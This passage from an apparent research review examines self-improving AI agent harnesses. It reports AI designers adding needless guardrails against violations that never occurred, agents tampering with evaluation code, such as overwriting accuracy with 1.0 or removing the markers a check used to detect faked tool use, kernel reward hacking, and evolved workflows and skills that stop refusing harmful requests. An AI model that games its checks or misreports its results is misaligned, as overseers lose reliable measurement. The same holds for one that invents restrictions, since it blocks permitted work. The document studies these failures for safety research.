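| Bank, MiniSWE, AHE | 27.4 | Clearer tool output: 28.2 | New instructions: 32.1 | 32.9 |
| Bank, MiniSWE, HyperAgents | 27.4 | Structured tools: 34.4 | Service workflow: 32.0 | 32.6 |
| Bank, Codex, AHE | 30.3 | Guidance added by code: 29.6 | New prompt and skills: 34.8 | 36.2 |
| Bank, Codex, HyperAgents | 30.3 | Guidance added by code: 37.2 | New skills: 36.5 | 36.9 |
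| Coding, MiniSWE, AHE | 65.9 | Fixed instructions: 67.7 | Submission guard: 69.1 | 70.2 |
| Coding, MiniSWE, GEPA | 65.9 | Task guidance: 67.3 | Different shell: 64.0 | 68.5 |
| Coding, Codex, AHE | 69.9 | New prompt and skills: 70.2 | Lasting context: 69.9 | 72.1 |
| Coding, Codex, HyperAgents | 69.9 | New instructions: 69.1 | Environment setup: 68.0 | 72.6 |

Success rates typically varied by two to five points between passes, so small differences mean little. The largest gain from a single part came from giving the bank agent structured tools instead of shell commands. Wang and colleagues also tried generic reminders, such as telling the agent to check its tools and verify its work. Fifteen of the sixteen parts did better than the matching reminder, which is decent evidence that most of the parts do something specific.

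A part's name is a poor guide to how well it works, though. Wang and colleagues call one part of each Codex agent for the bank "orchestration". In both agents, this part is outer code that recognises a customer-service task and adds guidance to the prompt. The guidance lowered average success by 0.7 points in one agent and raised it by 6.9 in the other. Both versions give similar advice about using the exact tool and finishing the work, so a reader probably couldn't have told which was better.

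The submission guard is a better case for reading the code. When a check is failing, the guard warns the agent once, but if the agent repeats the same submission, it can go through. One of the guard's settings is called "pause_submit_for_unresolved_verifier_failures", so a reviewer could easily think the agent can't submit work while a check is failing.

Whether a part helps also depends on what surrounds it. Wang and colleagues measure this with

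$$I = (S_{AB} - S_0) - \big[(S_A - S_0) + (S_B - S_0)\big]$$

where $S_0$ is the starting agent's average success, $S_A$ and $S_B$ are the averages with one part added, and $S_{AB}$ is the average for the whole agent. If the parts simply add up, *I* is zero. For HyperAgents' MiniSWE agent for the bank it was −6.3, with a 95% interval from −11.7 to −1.2. The service workflow added 4.6 points by itself, but the agent with structured tools scored slightly worse with the workflow than without it. (The workflow had to refer to shell commands when the structured tools were missing, so the wording differed a little between the two versions.)

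In HyperAgents' Codex agent for coding, each part alone lowered average success, yet the whole agent gained 2.7 points. To learn what a part contributes, a reviewer therefore has to remove it from the finished system, and can't assume that the result would hold in another system.

There are two reasons for caution about this study. Wang and colleagues drew the boundaries between the parts after the searches had finished, and they chose agents whose changes they could separate cleanly, which are presumably among the easier ones to understand. They also measured whether each part helped, not whether it did what its name suggests. In the invented example, the bias check helped even though it screened for size.

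### Fixes for failures that never happened

A part can do what its name says and still be unnecessary. *Phantom Guardrails* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sets up a case in which a designer should do nothing. This is a different team from the one that studied evolved agents.

The designer read records of a simple board game, with every move marked legal or illegal, and chose from a menu of four changes to the harness. One was a guard against a "special-rule violation". The only such violation was illegal castling, a chess move that the game's move generator could not produce. A program could therefore check any violation the designer claimed to have found. Five models each served as the designer in 12 runs per condition.

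| What the designer saw | Runs that switched on the guard |
|---|---|
| Games with an illegal castling move inserted by hand | 60 of 60 |
| Legal games with nothing unusual in them | 0 of 60 |
| Legal games, a few of which happened to repeat a square | 15 of 60 |

In those 15 runs, the designer cited violations that did not exist. One explanation it gave was that repeated moves to the same position "likely violate a special-rule". GLM-5.1 accounted for 11 of the 15 runs, and two of the five models never did this, so this weakness of some designers may not be general.

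Wang and colleagues think the models imported the rule from other board games, such as chess, which has a rule about repeated positions. When the researchers planted three other patterns, such as moves along a fixed diagonal, that were just as noticeable but matched no familiar rule, none of 180 runs switched on the guard. The invented failures also disappeared when the records included a sentence saying that the set of rules was complete, or when the instructions did not describe the games as "failing".

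A loop that kept any change unless it lowered the score could still let the guard in. Here the instructions were neutral, and the designer could see that the score was already perfect. The guard was in 1 of 60 harnesses after the first round and 11 of 60 after the fourth. This loop could add guards but not remove them. Given a chance to reconsider, designers removed the guard 88% of the time. Requiring the designer to cite a real failure, which the program then confirmed, kept the guard out of all 60 harnesses and still let in the fixes for real faults.

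In the removal test, taking this guard out changes nothing. It works correctly in the altered-input test, where it blocks an illegal castling move if someone inserts one. Its name is accurate, but a reviewer who asks why the guard is there will read about a rule that the game doesn't have.

Something similar could happen in the iron review. A designer notices four trials from the same hospital and adds a component that removes duplicate reports of the same trial. The four trials are separate, so the component removes nothing and the score stays the same. A year later, a maintainer assumes that duplicates once caused trouble and is afraid to delete the component.

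The board game is a toy example, and its designers picked from a menu instead of writing code. But *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes the same danger in full harnesses. A designer that looks at one failed run at a time can add needless restrictions and gradually fill the instructions with contradictory rules. The paper also describes HarnessBank, a system that checks run records to confirm that new code executes and brings a net gain. The castling guard would fail that check by itself because it improves nothing, but it might pass alongside useful changes. In the board game, a loop that required a higher score rejected the guard on its own but accepted it in 2 of 60 harnesses, along with fixes for real faults.

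*ReFlect* (2026) describes a different mismatch between name and function, which apparently arose without an automated search. A prompt told the model to stop at intervals and reflect on its own reasoning. Over 90% of the reflections were stock phrases saying that all was well. Reflecting changed an answer in 1 of 60 runs with a Qwen model and in none of 60 with a Llama model. Removing the step would have quickly shown how little it did.

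### Gibberish, English and vectors

The parts discussed so far were in readable English or code, but a search doesn't have to produce either. *RLPrompt* (2022) used reinforcement learning to find prompts that made small language models such as GPT-2 perform well. The effective prompts were incoherent, but they often still worked on a different model.

This counts against the idea that swapping the models in a system will keep its instructions in ordinary English, since the gibberish still worked after a swap. But these were short prompts for models that are now very old, so the problem may not arise with instructions passed between modern models.

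In most newer methods, a language model writes the prompts, and they come out readable. In *GEPA* (2025), a model reads records of earlier attempts, explains in English what went wrong and revises the prompt. Across six tasks, this beat a standard form of reinforcement learning by 6% on average, with up to 35 times fewer attempts. Prompts can evidently be readable without performing worse. One part that GEPA produced in *Beneath the Surface* is a plain reminder for a coding agent to preserve fragile evidence and deliver exactly the files requested. But the prompts are readable because the model that writes them normally writes English, and scoring them on correct answers doesn't require them to be in English.

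Readable reasons can still be wrong. *Reflective Prompt Tuning through Language Model Function-Calling* (2026) compared the faults a model diagnosed with the change in score after the next revision. On questions that need several facts, some of the largest gains followed concrete diagnoses, such as misreading the question or answering at the wrong level of detail. On a set of formula problems, most diagnoses preceded similar small gains, perhaps because the faults tended to occur together. The comparison can't show that fixing the diagnosed fault caused the gain.

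*BenchTrace* (2026) separates noticing a failure, finding the step where it happened and explaining it. Agents that got all three right were significantly better at avoiding the failure later. Agents that found the right step but not the right explanation tended to do worse. In the iron review, a designer could likewise trace a bad answer to the bias check, misunderstand why the check failed, and make the check worse with a readable edit.

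Other developers have components communicate without any text. Before a language model produces a word, it represents what it has read as long lists of numbers, called vectors, and one component can pass these directly to another. This saves time writing and reading, and may preserve information that text would leave out. *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) passes a model's stored internal state between agents without extra training. It reports higher accuracy than similar systems that exchange text, and roughly four times the speed. *Cache-to-Cache* (2025) trains a small network to translate one model's internal state into another's, and reports accuracy a few points above text exchange at about twice the speed.

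It is much harder to test whether a part does what its name says when the parts exchange vectors instead of words. If the bias check sends the words "high risk", a reviewer can change them to "low risk" and see whether the synthesis changes, but nobody can make that edit by hand in a list of thousands of numbers. A reviewer could still remove the message or substitute one from a different study, but would have to translate a person's verdict into vectors before substituting it. Training the sender and receiver together would also bring back the problem with MuZero, whose internal states need not describe a board.

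### An experiment that would settle more

Most of the parts in *Beneath the Surface* did more than a generic reminder, so searches produce more than decoration. But a part's name, and the designer's reason for adding it, need to be tested before anyone accepts them. Reading the code catches some errors, as with the submission guard, but it is a poor way to tell how much a part will help. This fits a weaker form of Hu and colleagues' view, in which people have to run the code as well as read it.

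None of these studies measures whether names fit worse as a search goes on, so the pessimistic view's main prediction is untested. To test it, researchers could save designs from rounds 1, 10 and 20 of several searches, along with the names and reasons the designer gave. One group of readers would see only the names and reasons, and another would also see the code. Both groups would predict what happens when someone removes each part, replaces it or alters its input. For comparison, both groups would do the same with hand-written designs and with designs a reviewer approved before anyone ran them.

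If the pessimists are right, both groups' predictions should get worse in later rounds. If Hu and colleagues are right, predictions by readers with the code should stay much more accurate than predictions by readers without it. Ought's view implies that the approved designs should be easier to predict than the ones a search selected. The searches in *Beneath the Surface* cost roughly $700 to $2,400 each, so most of the expense would probably be the readers' time.

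## Whether the designer games the score it is given

A designer can name every part accurately and still deliver a system that is worse than its score suggests. The cause can be reward hacking, or it can be luck, because a search that tries many designs and keeps the highest-scoring one tends to keep one that scored well partly by luck.

The three views differ only on reward hacking. Ought expects it wherever designs are selected based on their results. Hu and colleagues' view relies on people noticing reward hacking in the code, while the pessimistic view implies that developers under pressure won't look very hard for it. But luck also inflates scores and is easy to mistake for gaming.

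### The best of 25 equal designs

Suppose a designer writes 25 versions of the iron review, and each would answer exactly half of all possible questions correctly. A program scores each version once on 20 questions. The standard error of a score, which is roughly how far a typical score lands from the truth, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{20}} \approx 0.112$$

or about 11 points. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the highest of 25 scores is on average 1.97 standard errors above the true value:

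$$0.50 + 1.97 \times 0.112 \approx 0.72$$

The search will therefore return a design that scores about 72%, even though all the designs are equally good. Nobody has cheated, and a reviewer who reads the winning code will find nothing wrong with it.

These numbers of designs and questions come from a real search. Hu and colleagues ran their search on the ARC puzzles for 25 rounds with 20 validation questions. They ran each design on those questions five times, which helps only with some kinds of luck. If every answer is a coin toss, five runs amount to 100 tosses, and the best design appears to score about 60%. But if a design always solves certain puzzles and always fails others, its luck lies in which 20 puzzles it got, and running them again changes nothing. (The designs also share the same questions and borrow from one another, so their errors aren't fully independent, which probably makes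 the illusion smaller.)

Testing the chosen design on new questions removes the inflation in its score. On 60 new questions, the design that seemed to score 72% would score 50% on average, give or take about six points, with chance equally likely to raise or lower its score. This works only if nobody uses the new questions to choose a design. If someone runs all 25 designs on them and reports the highest score, the best design will again look better than it is, at about 63%.

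*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a search with a gap of this kind. Its system, the DGM, is a coding agent that repeatedly edits its own code and keeps an archive of the resulting versions. Over 80 rounds, its score on 50 programming tasks from the Polyglot benchmark rose from 14.0% to 38.0%. On the full benchmark, the starting agent, which no search had selected, scored about the same (14.2%), but the best agent scored only 30.7%. The agent did improve, but its gain on the full benchmark was about 30% smaller than on the 50 tasks. Luck may not explain the whole gap, because the agents read records of their own attempts at the 50 tasks and may have fitted themselves to those tasks.

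Luck can also misdirect a search. In many loops, each accepted design becomes the starting point for the next, so a single lucky acceptance can spoil everything that follows. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) warn of this problem in their own system in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*. The usual protection is a gate, a test that a new design must pass to be accepted. In Shah and Kathrotia's framework, the system accepts a new harness only if it does no worse than the starting one on held-out tasks. But if dozens of candidates try to pass the same gate, some will pass by luck, so the final design still needs to be tested on questions that the gate never used.

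### When fresh questions don't help

Luck on one set of questions doesn't carry over to another, so testing a system on fresh questions can reveal when a high score was luck. It won't reveal that a score was raised by a change to the way the system produces or records its results, because that change also affects the score on the new questions.

Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026), in *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, illustrate this with a change to a harness in which most of the edits are harmless. Two lines, however, replace the measured accuracy with 1.0 just before the program saves it. This agent would score 100% on the original questions, on fresh ones, and on questions with no right answer. (The first authors of *Beneath the Surface* and *Phantom Guardrails* are also called Wang, but the teams are different.)

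Wang and colleagues classify each case of tampering in two ways. The first is the functional role of the operation that goes wrong:

- **Execution** loads, configures and runs a design.
- **Evaluation** turns its outputs into scores or judgements.
- **Selection** uses the scores to keep or reject designs.
- **Recording** writes down versions, results and decisions.
- **Propagation** carries designs, records or memory into later rounds.

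The second is the obligation that the change breaks. The examples in this table apply their seven obligations to the iron review.

| Obligation | What has to hold | A change that would break it |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement validity | A measurement supports the conclusion people draw from it | Scoring how confident an answer sounds and calling the result accuracy |
| Representational fidelity | A record matches what happened | Saving a score of 100% whatever the real score was |
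| Procedural integrity | A step follows the procedure that governs it | Retrying failed questions when the rules allow one attempt |
| Authorization and access boundaries | Actions stay within permitted limits | Letting the search component open the answer key |
| Protected artifact and state integrity | Protected files keep their proper contents | Rewriting the benchmark's harder questions |
| Provenance and source attribution | Each item has the right source and version attached | Crediting a new design with an older design's score |
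| Required-set completeness | Nothing required is missing when someone judges the set or passes it on | Dropping crashed runs before averaging |

The overwritten accuracy counts as a failure of representational fidelity in recording.

### How well models find tampering

Real harness changes have no labels marking which edits are tampering, so Wang and colleagues borrowed an old method from software testing, in which testers plant known faults in a program and count how many an inspector finds. They had the model GPT-5.6 Sol insert one to five pairs of edits into each of a set of recorded changes from the DGM, HyperAgents and AFlow (which searches over workflows written as code).

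In each pair of edits, one breaks a chosen obligation, while the other is in the same place and seems to serve the same purpose but breaks nothing. The same model wrote both, so an auditor can't tell them apart by writing style. People checked part of the resulting collection by hand.

Wang and colleagues gave auditors two tasks. In the easier one (1,765 examples), the auditor sees which lines to judge and decides whether they are tampering. In the harder one (1,801 examples), it gets the whole change and has to find the tampered lines itself. The table's first column of results comes from the easier task, and the rest from the harder one.

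| Auditor | Marked lines judged correctly | Planted tampering found | Harmless twins wrongly flagged | Obligation named correctly | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 84.2% | 9.4% | 55.2% | $169 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 89.6% | 74.9% | 6.3% | 46.0% | $8 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 89.1% | 79.0% | 6.2% | 53.0% | $93 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.6% | 86.7% | 9.3% | 61.3% | $244 |
| Grok 4.6 | 83.6% | 59.8% | 3.2% | 40.1% | $120 |
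| Claude Sonnet 5 | 80.0% | 58.7% | 7.4% | 32.5% | $69 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 56.0% | 24.8% | 0.2% | 16.4% | $15 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 53.7% | 48.2% | 35.2% | 13.6% | $4 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, trained for the task | 53.5% | 83.4% | 81.2% | 59.2% | $4 |
| fastText, trained for the task | 56.2% | 31.3% | 9.5% | – | – |
| Random guessing | 49.6% | 7.6% | 8.5% | 1.0% | – |

This is fairly encouraging for the view that readable code helps people keep control. A strong model that reads the code can usually recognise tampering when someone points to the right lines, and can find most of it unaided. The detection rate alone can be misleading, though. After training, the small Qwen model flagged 83% of the tampering but also 81% of the harmless twins, so a flag from it is almost no evidence of tampering.

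fastText, a simple program that classifies text by the words it contains, did only slightly better than chance on the marked lines. Searching for suspicious words is therefore unlikely to replace reading the code.

The planted edits may differ from natural ones, however. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote them with real examples in its prompt, and it also found more of them than any other sensible auditor. The twins stop an auditor from using style to tell tampering from harmless edits, but it could still use style to tell planted edits from the surrounding code. That would make its search much easier than in a real run.

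### What the audit flagged

Wang and colleagues chose Luna for the real audit because it was cheap and reasonably accurate. They applied it once to every round of the main published runs of four self-improving systems. They also included ScientistOne, an automated research system whose agents edit shared workspaces and settings, though the system doesn't redesign its own harness.

| System | Rounds with at least one flag | Flags per round | Total flags | Role in which many flags fell |
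|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS (Hu and colleagues' search) | 84.6% | 1.12 | 145 | Execution, 42% |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 0.94 | 425 | Evaluation, 59% |
| DGM | 63.1% | 1.18 | 166 | Recording, 30% |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 | 17 | Execution, 41% |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 | 21 | Evaluation, 38% |

The obligations flagged as violated also varied by system. Half of the flags in HyperAgents and 41% of those in ADAS concerned procedural integrity, while 48% of those in AFlow concerned provenance. The DGM's flags were more spread out, with 27% about records that didn't match events and 22% about missing items. Wang and colleagues conclude that an audit focused on one kind of tampering would miss a lot in some systems. That seems right, although the exact shares are uncertain because Luna named the right obligation for only about three fifths of the planted tampering it found.

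Many flagged edits also lasted. Wang and colleagues traced the ancestry of the best agent in each run and counted the flagged edits still active in that agent. The average was 5.2 in HyperAgents and 3.5 in the DGM, compared with 1.0 in ScientistOne and 0.3 in AFlow. Some flagged edits from the first ten rounds of HyperAgents and the DGM survived to the end of runs of 80 to 100 rounds. AFlow's runs lasted at most 20 rounds, and several of its final agents had no flagged edits in their ancestry. The published ADAS files don't record which design came from which, so nobody can trace its ancestry this way.

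Later versions inherit the flaws of earlier ones, which is a good reason to audit early. But the persistence of the flagged edits doesn't show that they helped these agents win. An edit with no effect on the score can survive because it was introduced alongside a useful one, as the needless castling guard was in the board game. Finding out whether selection favours tampering would require comparing the winners' ancestors with the versions that left no successful descendants.

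### How far to believe the flags

The published rates, including the 84.6% tampering rate, count everything that Luna flagged. Wang and colleagues inspected a sample of its predictions by hand, but they didn't limit the rates to cases that a person had confirmed.

Even a good auditor can be wrong most of the time if tampering is rare. Let *π* be the share of edits that really are tampering, *r* the share of those that the auditor finds, and *f* the share of harmless edits that it wrongly flags. The share of flags that are correct is

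$$\frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

Suppose 50 edits in 1,000 are tampering. Luna flags 74.9% of tampering edits and 6.3% of harmless ones, so it would flag about 37 of those 50 and about 60 of the 950 harmless ones. Only 38.5% of its flags would be correct. If 20% of edits were tampering, about 75% of the flags would be correct, and at 50% about 92% would be. We can't tell from the audit which of these cases we are in without an independent estimate of *π*, the share of edits that are tampering.

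Luna's two rates are also per planted edit, averaged over the changes that contained them, whereas the published figures are per round. A round can contain many edits, and a single false flag marks the whole round. If each harmless edit independently had a 6.3% chance of being flagged, a round with ten of them would have a 48% chance of at least one false flag. With twenty, the chance would be 73%, about the rate for HyperAgents, without any tampering.

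The real chance is probably lower, because the planted twins closely resemble tampering and most ordinary edits don't. Still, the same auditor would tend to flag systems more often if they make larger changes per round, which may partly explain AFlow's low rate. Luna also misses about a quarter of planted tampering, so some of the unflagged rounds may contain tampering.

The breadth of the definition matters at least as much as auditor error. Wang and colleagues describe tampering as a shortcut that raises measured performance without a real gain, but their labels depend only on what changed in the code, regardless of what the designer intended or whether the new version benefited. An accidental bug can therefore count as tampering. For example, the "Structured Feedback and Ensemble Agent" from Hu and colleagues' search accidentally overwrites two of its three experts' comments. That plausibly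 breaks the obligation of completeness, but if anything it made the agent worse.

ADAS's high rate is the hardest to interpret as gaming. Its designer writes only the function that answers questions, and the surrounding program does the scoring. The designer therefore has less opportunity to forge a result than in HyperAgents, where it can also rewrite the procedure that proposes changes. Many of ADAS's 145 flags may be faults like the lost comments.

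Zhang and colleagues also found no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour in the agents the DGM generated, although Luna flagged 63.1% of its rounds. Both findings can be correct, since careless edits can break obligations without malice. Most plausibly, the audit found many sloppy or improper edits, of which an unknown and probably much smaller share inflated a score. People could estimate that share by undoing the flagged edits in a random sample of flagged rounds and measuring the agent again with a scorer it can't change.

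### A perfect score with the problem unsolved

The people who built one system reported the problem themselves, so nobody has to rely on an automated auditor. Zhang and colleagues had noticed that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model inside their agent, sometimes made up its tool use. In a long session, it might write out results showing every test passing when it hadn't run anything. They gave the DGM the task of reducing this.

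To measure success, Zhang and colleagues had the agent's code insert special markers in its log whenever it used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's ordinary text, the model was imitating a tool instead of using one. An agent got up to one point for avoiding this and, once it had, up to one more for using tools in every call. The researchers hid the checking code from the agent and told it to leave the markers alone.

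In a run of 150 rounds, one line of agents improved the detection of invented tool use and then tried ways to prevent it. The best agent in that line scored 1.67 out of 2. Another agent reached a perfect 2.0 after two modifications, but its model still invented tool use. The agent had removed the markers that the check used to detect it.

The scoring used only three tasks, but using new tasks or many more tasks would have given the same false result, because the markers would have been missing there too.

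The edit is also short and readable, and a comment in the new code, "use structured format instead of text markers", makes it look like ordinary tidying. It may have been tidying, since the code alone doesn't show whether the model meant to defeat the check. The search would have rewarded the edit either way. A loop that selects by score can produce reward hacking even when the designer doesn't intend it, because the loop also keeps edits that raise the score by accidentally breaking the measurement.

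Zhang and colleagues found that this kind of gaming was more frequent when the agent could see the checking code. Hiding the code evidently helped, but it wasn't enough while the agent could still edit the code that held the check's evidence.

The DGM's results on programming look much sounder, and its gains carried over to new tasks and models. The best agent from a search on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, scored 28.9% on Polyglot, twice the starting agent's 14.2%. With a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5% of the SWE-bench tasks, against 19.0% for the starting agent. These benchmarks test the code that an agent hands in, and the scoring is outside the agent's own code, so an agent can't raise its score just by changing its own log. The same kind of designer, working in nearly the same way, produced a false success when the measurement depended on its own log.

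### A lineage that hacked less

Srikanth and colleagues, at the company Weco AI, found that later designs gamed their measures less than earlier ones in AIDE², their system for improving an agent that does machine-learning research. This is evidence against the idea that selecting designs by score steadily makes them better at cheating.

AIDE² has two loops, with a different score for each. In the inner loop, a research agent works on a task, such as training a model to make accurate predictions. It tries one solution after another, guided by a public score, until it has spent a fixed budget. It then hands in one solution, which the system scores on private data. If $p_1, \dots, p_T$ are an agent's private scores on *T* tasks, its grade is their average:

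$$G = \frac{p_1 + p_2 + \cdots + p_T}{T}$$

In the outer loop, a second agent rewrites the first agent's code, and the system keeps the new version only if its grade *G* beats the best so far. Raising the public score without doing the task better doesn't help an agent unless the trick also works on the private data. The fixed budget stops a version from winning by using more resources.

The iron review could use the same arrangement. Each version of the review would refine its answers using feedback on how well they match one set of published reviews. The search would then choose between versions by comparing their final answers with a different set.

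This separation changed which designs were kept. Across three runs, about a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had beaten the current best agent on the public score. A loop that used only the public score would have counted all of these as improvements. Some may have been good designs that scored poorly on the private data by chance, but at least some probably relied on tricks or overfitting.

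In the main run, the system tried 99 rewrites over eight days and accepted seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the 0.749 of an agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. Because the outer loop chose agents by this grade, luck could have inflated it, so Srikanth and colleagues also tested the final agent on four benchmarks that had played no part in the search. It matched or beat the engineers' agent on all four.

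Srikanth and colleagues measured reward hacking on a kind of task the search had never used. An agent had to speed up a kernel, a small program that runs on a graphics chip, and could see only how fast the kernel ran by itself. The researchers then put the kernels into programs that train real neural networks. They counted a case as reward hacking if a kernel ran more than 2% faster by itself but either crashed during training or kept less than half of that speedup.

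| Agent | Share of 38 cases counted as reward hacking |
|---|---|
| Starting agent | 55% |
| Best agent after 47 rewrites | 39% |
| Best agent after 85 rewrites | 32% |
| Agent designed by engineers | 39% |

With 38 cases in total, these percentages correspond to 21, 15, 12 and 15 cases. The fall from 21 to 12 would be somewhat unlikely to happen by chance, but the final agent's lead over the engineers' agent is only three cases and could easily be luck. The agents also come from a single search, so another search might go differently.

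As in the harness audit, the definition of reward hacking doesn't depend on intent, so a kernel that an agent wrote in good faith counts if it works badly inside a larger program. A low rate doesn't by itself show that an agent's kernels are useful, because an agent that never sped up any kernel would have a rate of zero. Still, the result is evidence against a simple version of the pessimistic view, in which more rounds of selection always mean more gaming.

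The separate scores may be the cause, but Srikanth and colleagues don't claim to know. They didn't run the same search with a single score for comparison, and they didn't measure hacking with each accepted rewrite removed. By the end, the agent also had a new way of choosing what to try next, much shorter prompts and several safeguards, and any of these might have mattered.

An obvious candidate for the cause of the fall is the reminder, now included in every request for code, that private data will decide the score and that the model should prefer solutions that generalise. If this reminder caused the fall, developers could get much of the benefit by adding a sentence to a prompt. Another safeguard, a rule against choosing solutions with a lucky high score, can hardly be the cause, because Srikanth and colleagues replayed it on the held-out runs and found that it had never changed the agent's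 choice. They acknowledge that the discovered agents are complex and hard to interpret, and that some of their parts may be useless leftovers.

The accepted changes also include a repair to a scoring program. On one task, a failure in any test case crashed the private scoring for all of them, and the final agent includes a small patch that prevents this. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the system repaired the broken evaluation when it might have exploited it, and the repair seems to have made the score more accurate.

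However, the patch also means that code written by the designer could affect how the system scored a private task, even though the separation hid the private data from the research agent. Shah and Kathrotia propose keeping grading scripts in read-only storage outside the agent's sandbox. A designer that found this bug would then have to report it and wait for someone else to fix it.

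## Whether safe parts make a safe system, and whether safety survives redesign

An AI designer that never tampers with the program that scores its work can still produce a system that harms people, even if every component passes its own tests.

Suppose a man asks the iron review whether supplements would help with his tiredness, and mentions that he has haemochromatosis, a condition in which the body stores too much iron. The first component turns his message into a searchable question about iron and tiredness in men. The search finds good trials, the bias check passes them, and the synthesis accurately reports a benefit. The advice could still harm him, because the first component left his condition out of the question.

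The narrowness that makes components legible also causes this problem, because a bias check that is given only the paper can't detect a danger that depends on who is asking. Testing components one at a time won't reveal this drawback of Ought's way of splitting tasks.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which applies the methods of safety engineering to AI, points out that accidents can happen even when no component has failed, because a system's behaviour also depends on how its parts, including the people in it, interact. Replacing all the components with one large model wouldn't avoid this problem. The paper describes such a model as many components, inputs and human decisions collapsed into one, so the interactions presumably remain inside it, where nobody can inspect them.

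### Approving components one at a time

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) contains a short proof that a company cannot, in general, rely on a list of approved components to ensure that any system built from them is safe.

Suppose there are two bias checks for the iron review, one that gives sound studies high ratings and one that gives them low ratings. There are also two synthesis components, one that relies on highly rated studies and one that relies on low-rated ones. Each check works with one of the syntheses, so all four components have to be on the list. But the list then also allows the mismatched pairs, which would base their advice on the worst studies.

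The company could also approve the connections, for example by requiring that a high rating always mean a sound study, which would fix this case. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) describes a harder case, in which two components are harmless separately but not together. One component may have a user's name and another an unnamed user's test results, and only a system with both can reveal a named person's illness. The paper proves that three capabilities are enough for this to happen. A diagram with arrows from one capability to another can't represent the danger, because neither of the first two capabilities leads to the third on its own.

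Harmful work can be split up in the same way. A model that would refuse a whole request may carry out each piece of it, because no piece looks harmful and the component is given nothing else. A monitor that read every component's context could put the pieces together. But *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* notes that the components may belong to different parties, each with its own safety checks.

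These proofs rule out a guarantee of safety, but they don't show how often safe components form an unsafe system, and a reviewer can still test the combinations in use. Redesign makes this testing laborious. Forty components form 780 pairs and 9,880 groups of three, and a change to one component affects 39 of the pairs and 741 of the groups. Software engineers have long tested for faults caused by combinations of settings, but according to *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026), research on agents has mostly looked for risks within a single component of the harness.

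### A workflow that stopped refusing

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested whether an ordinary search for better performance can make a system less safe. They ran AFlow, which searches over workflows written as code, for 20 rounds on programming problems, starting from a single call to the model Qwen2.5-72B. They then tested the starting workflow and the best evolved one on a benchmark of requests for harmful software, which the search had not used.

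The starting workflow refused 36.3% of the requests, and the evolved one refused 5.6%. The share of requests that succeeded rose from 54.4% to 83.1%.

Most people who read the evolved workflow would probably have approved it. It makes three separate attempts at an answer, and an ensemble component produces the final answer from them. Shao and colleagues found that the ensemble can favour the most detailed attempt, which may be the most harmful one when the request is harmful.

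A little arithmetic suggests how innocent the cause could be. If each attempt refused 36.3% of the time, independently of the others, all three would refuse only

$$0.363^3 \approx 0.048$$

or 4.8% of the time. An ensemble that simply preferred any answer to a refusal would therefore bring refusals close to the measured 5.6%. The attempts can't be fully independent, because a model refuses some requests much more reliably than others, so other features of the workflow may have contributed. But a refusal is never the right answer to an ordinary programming problem, and a search that scores only those problems will tend to keep a component that avoids refusing.

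This was one search, on a model that already complied with more than half of the requests. When Shao and colleagues told the ensemble to pay attention to safety, its refusal rate rose only to 13.1%.

Saving lessons from past work had a similar effect on an agent that was much safer to begin with. A coding agent running Qwen3-Coder-480B at first refused 99.4% of the requests in the same benchmark. After three rounds of saving lessons from ordinary software work, it refused 54.4%, although nobody had attacked or retrained it. Telling it to treat the lessons as references rather than rules raised the refusal rate to 66.9%.

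### Harm saved as a skill

Many agents now save procedures from past tasks as "skills", which are in effect components the system writes for itself. Suppose one user tells the system to skip the bias check in the iron review and give a firm answer, and the system saves this as its procedure for quick reviews. A later user who asks for a quick review will also get a firm answer with no bias check, but the instruction that explained this will be missing.

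*Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 525 tasks in 25 sequences. Each sequence alternates blocks of three harmful tasks with blocks of three related harmless ones until the agent has done nine of each, then ends with three harmless tasks in a new session. Between tasks, the test environment erases everything except the library of skills, so any harm that carries over has to come through it.

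The experiment covered four agents, including Claude Code and the open-source OpenClaw, all running on the same underlying model. Each was tested with five or six methods of evolving skills, for 21 combinations in total. All 21 wrote unsafe skills, 19 retrieved one in the new session, and 15 caused harm there. Evolving skills helped with harmless tasks in 15 combinations, but it made agents complete more of the harmful tasks in 17. Comparing the methods by usefulness alone would have missed this increase in harmful tasks completed.

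When Mao and colleagues replaced the harmful tasks with harmless ones, average harm in the new session fell from 13.1% to 1.5%. In two combinations they examined more closely, harm occurred in 16.0% of new-session tasks with no harmful tasks beforehand, 35.3% after the first three harmful tasks, and 41.3% after all nine, so most of the increase came from the first three.

In SafeEvolve, the proposed remedy, one component marks the unsafe passages in each new skill, and another may delete or narrow those passages but not add text. The system also favors low-risk skills during retrieval and retires skills that lead to harm. A variant, SafeEvolve-UP, first tests the edited skill on a few harmless tasks to check that it is still useful. The table gives results for OpenClaw in the new session, averaged over two methods of evolving skills.

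| Protection | Tasks that retrieved an unsafe skill | Tasks with harm | Harmless work completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3% | 21.3% | 53.3% |
| SafeEvolve's controls, judging only usefulness | 30.7% | 8.0% | 72.0% |
| ClawKeeper (safety skills, plug-ins and a separate watcher) | 25.3% | 7.3% | 59.3% |
| SecureClaw (fixed rules) | 24.7% | 4.7% | 60.0% |
| SafeEvolve | 8.7% | 4.0% | 40.7% |
| SafeEvolve-UP | 11.3% | 5.3% | 52.0% |

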